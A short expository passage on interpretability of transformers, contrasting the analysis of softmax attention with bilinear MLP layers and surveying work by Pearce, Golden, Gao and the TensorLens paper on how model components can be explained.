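The softmax makes the attention each source gets depend on every other source, a difficulty that bilinear MLP layers don't have. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes attention that replaces the softmax with a learned product of queries, keys and values. For fixed keys and values, its output is linear in the queries, and the attention weights no longer have to be positive or sum to one. But the keys and values still come from the text, and further layers multiply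 these products together. Even without attention, 12 stacked bilinear MLP layers can produce polynomials of degree 2^12 = 4,096.

Depth makes it harder to know which directions to study. A shallow classifier of handwritten digits has one output direction for each of the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues could use the weights alone to find its eigenvectors and to design patterns that made it misclassify images. The middle layers of a language model have no such labeled directions, so for those layers they took directions from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. Their method covers only MLP layers and does not explain where attention heads attend.

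*TensorLens* (2026) expresses a complete transformer, including its MLP layers and normalization, as one linear operator built from a high-order array of numbers. But the array depends on the input, so each new text requires a new one. The same is true of the matrices that Golden computed for Llama 3 and other models.

The weight-sparse models keep the softmax and the depth, yet Gao and colleagues could explain several of their attention patterns. In the quotation-mark circuit, the query is nearly constant and a single channel supplies the key, so there are few terms to follow and it is clear which source will receive the most attention. This suggests that much of the difficulty in ordinary models comes from the number of terms that interact in each attention score, not only from the arithmetic that combines them.
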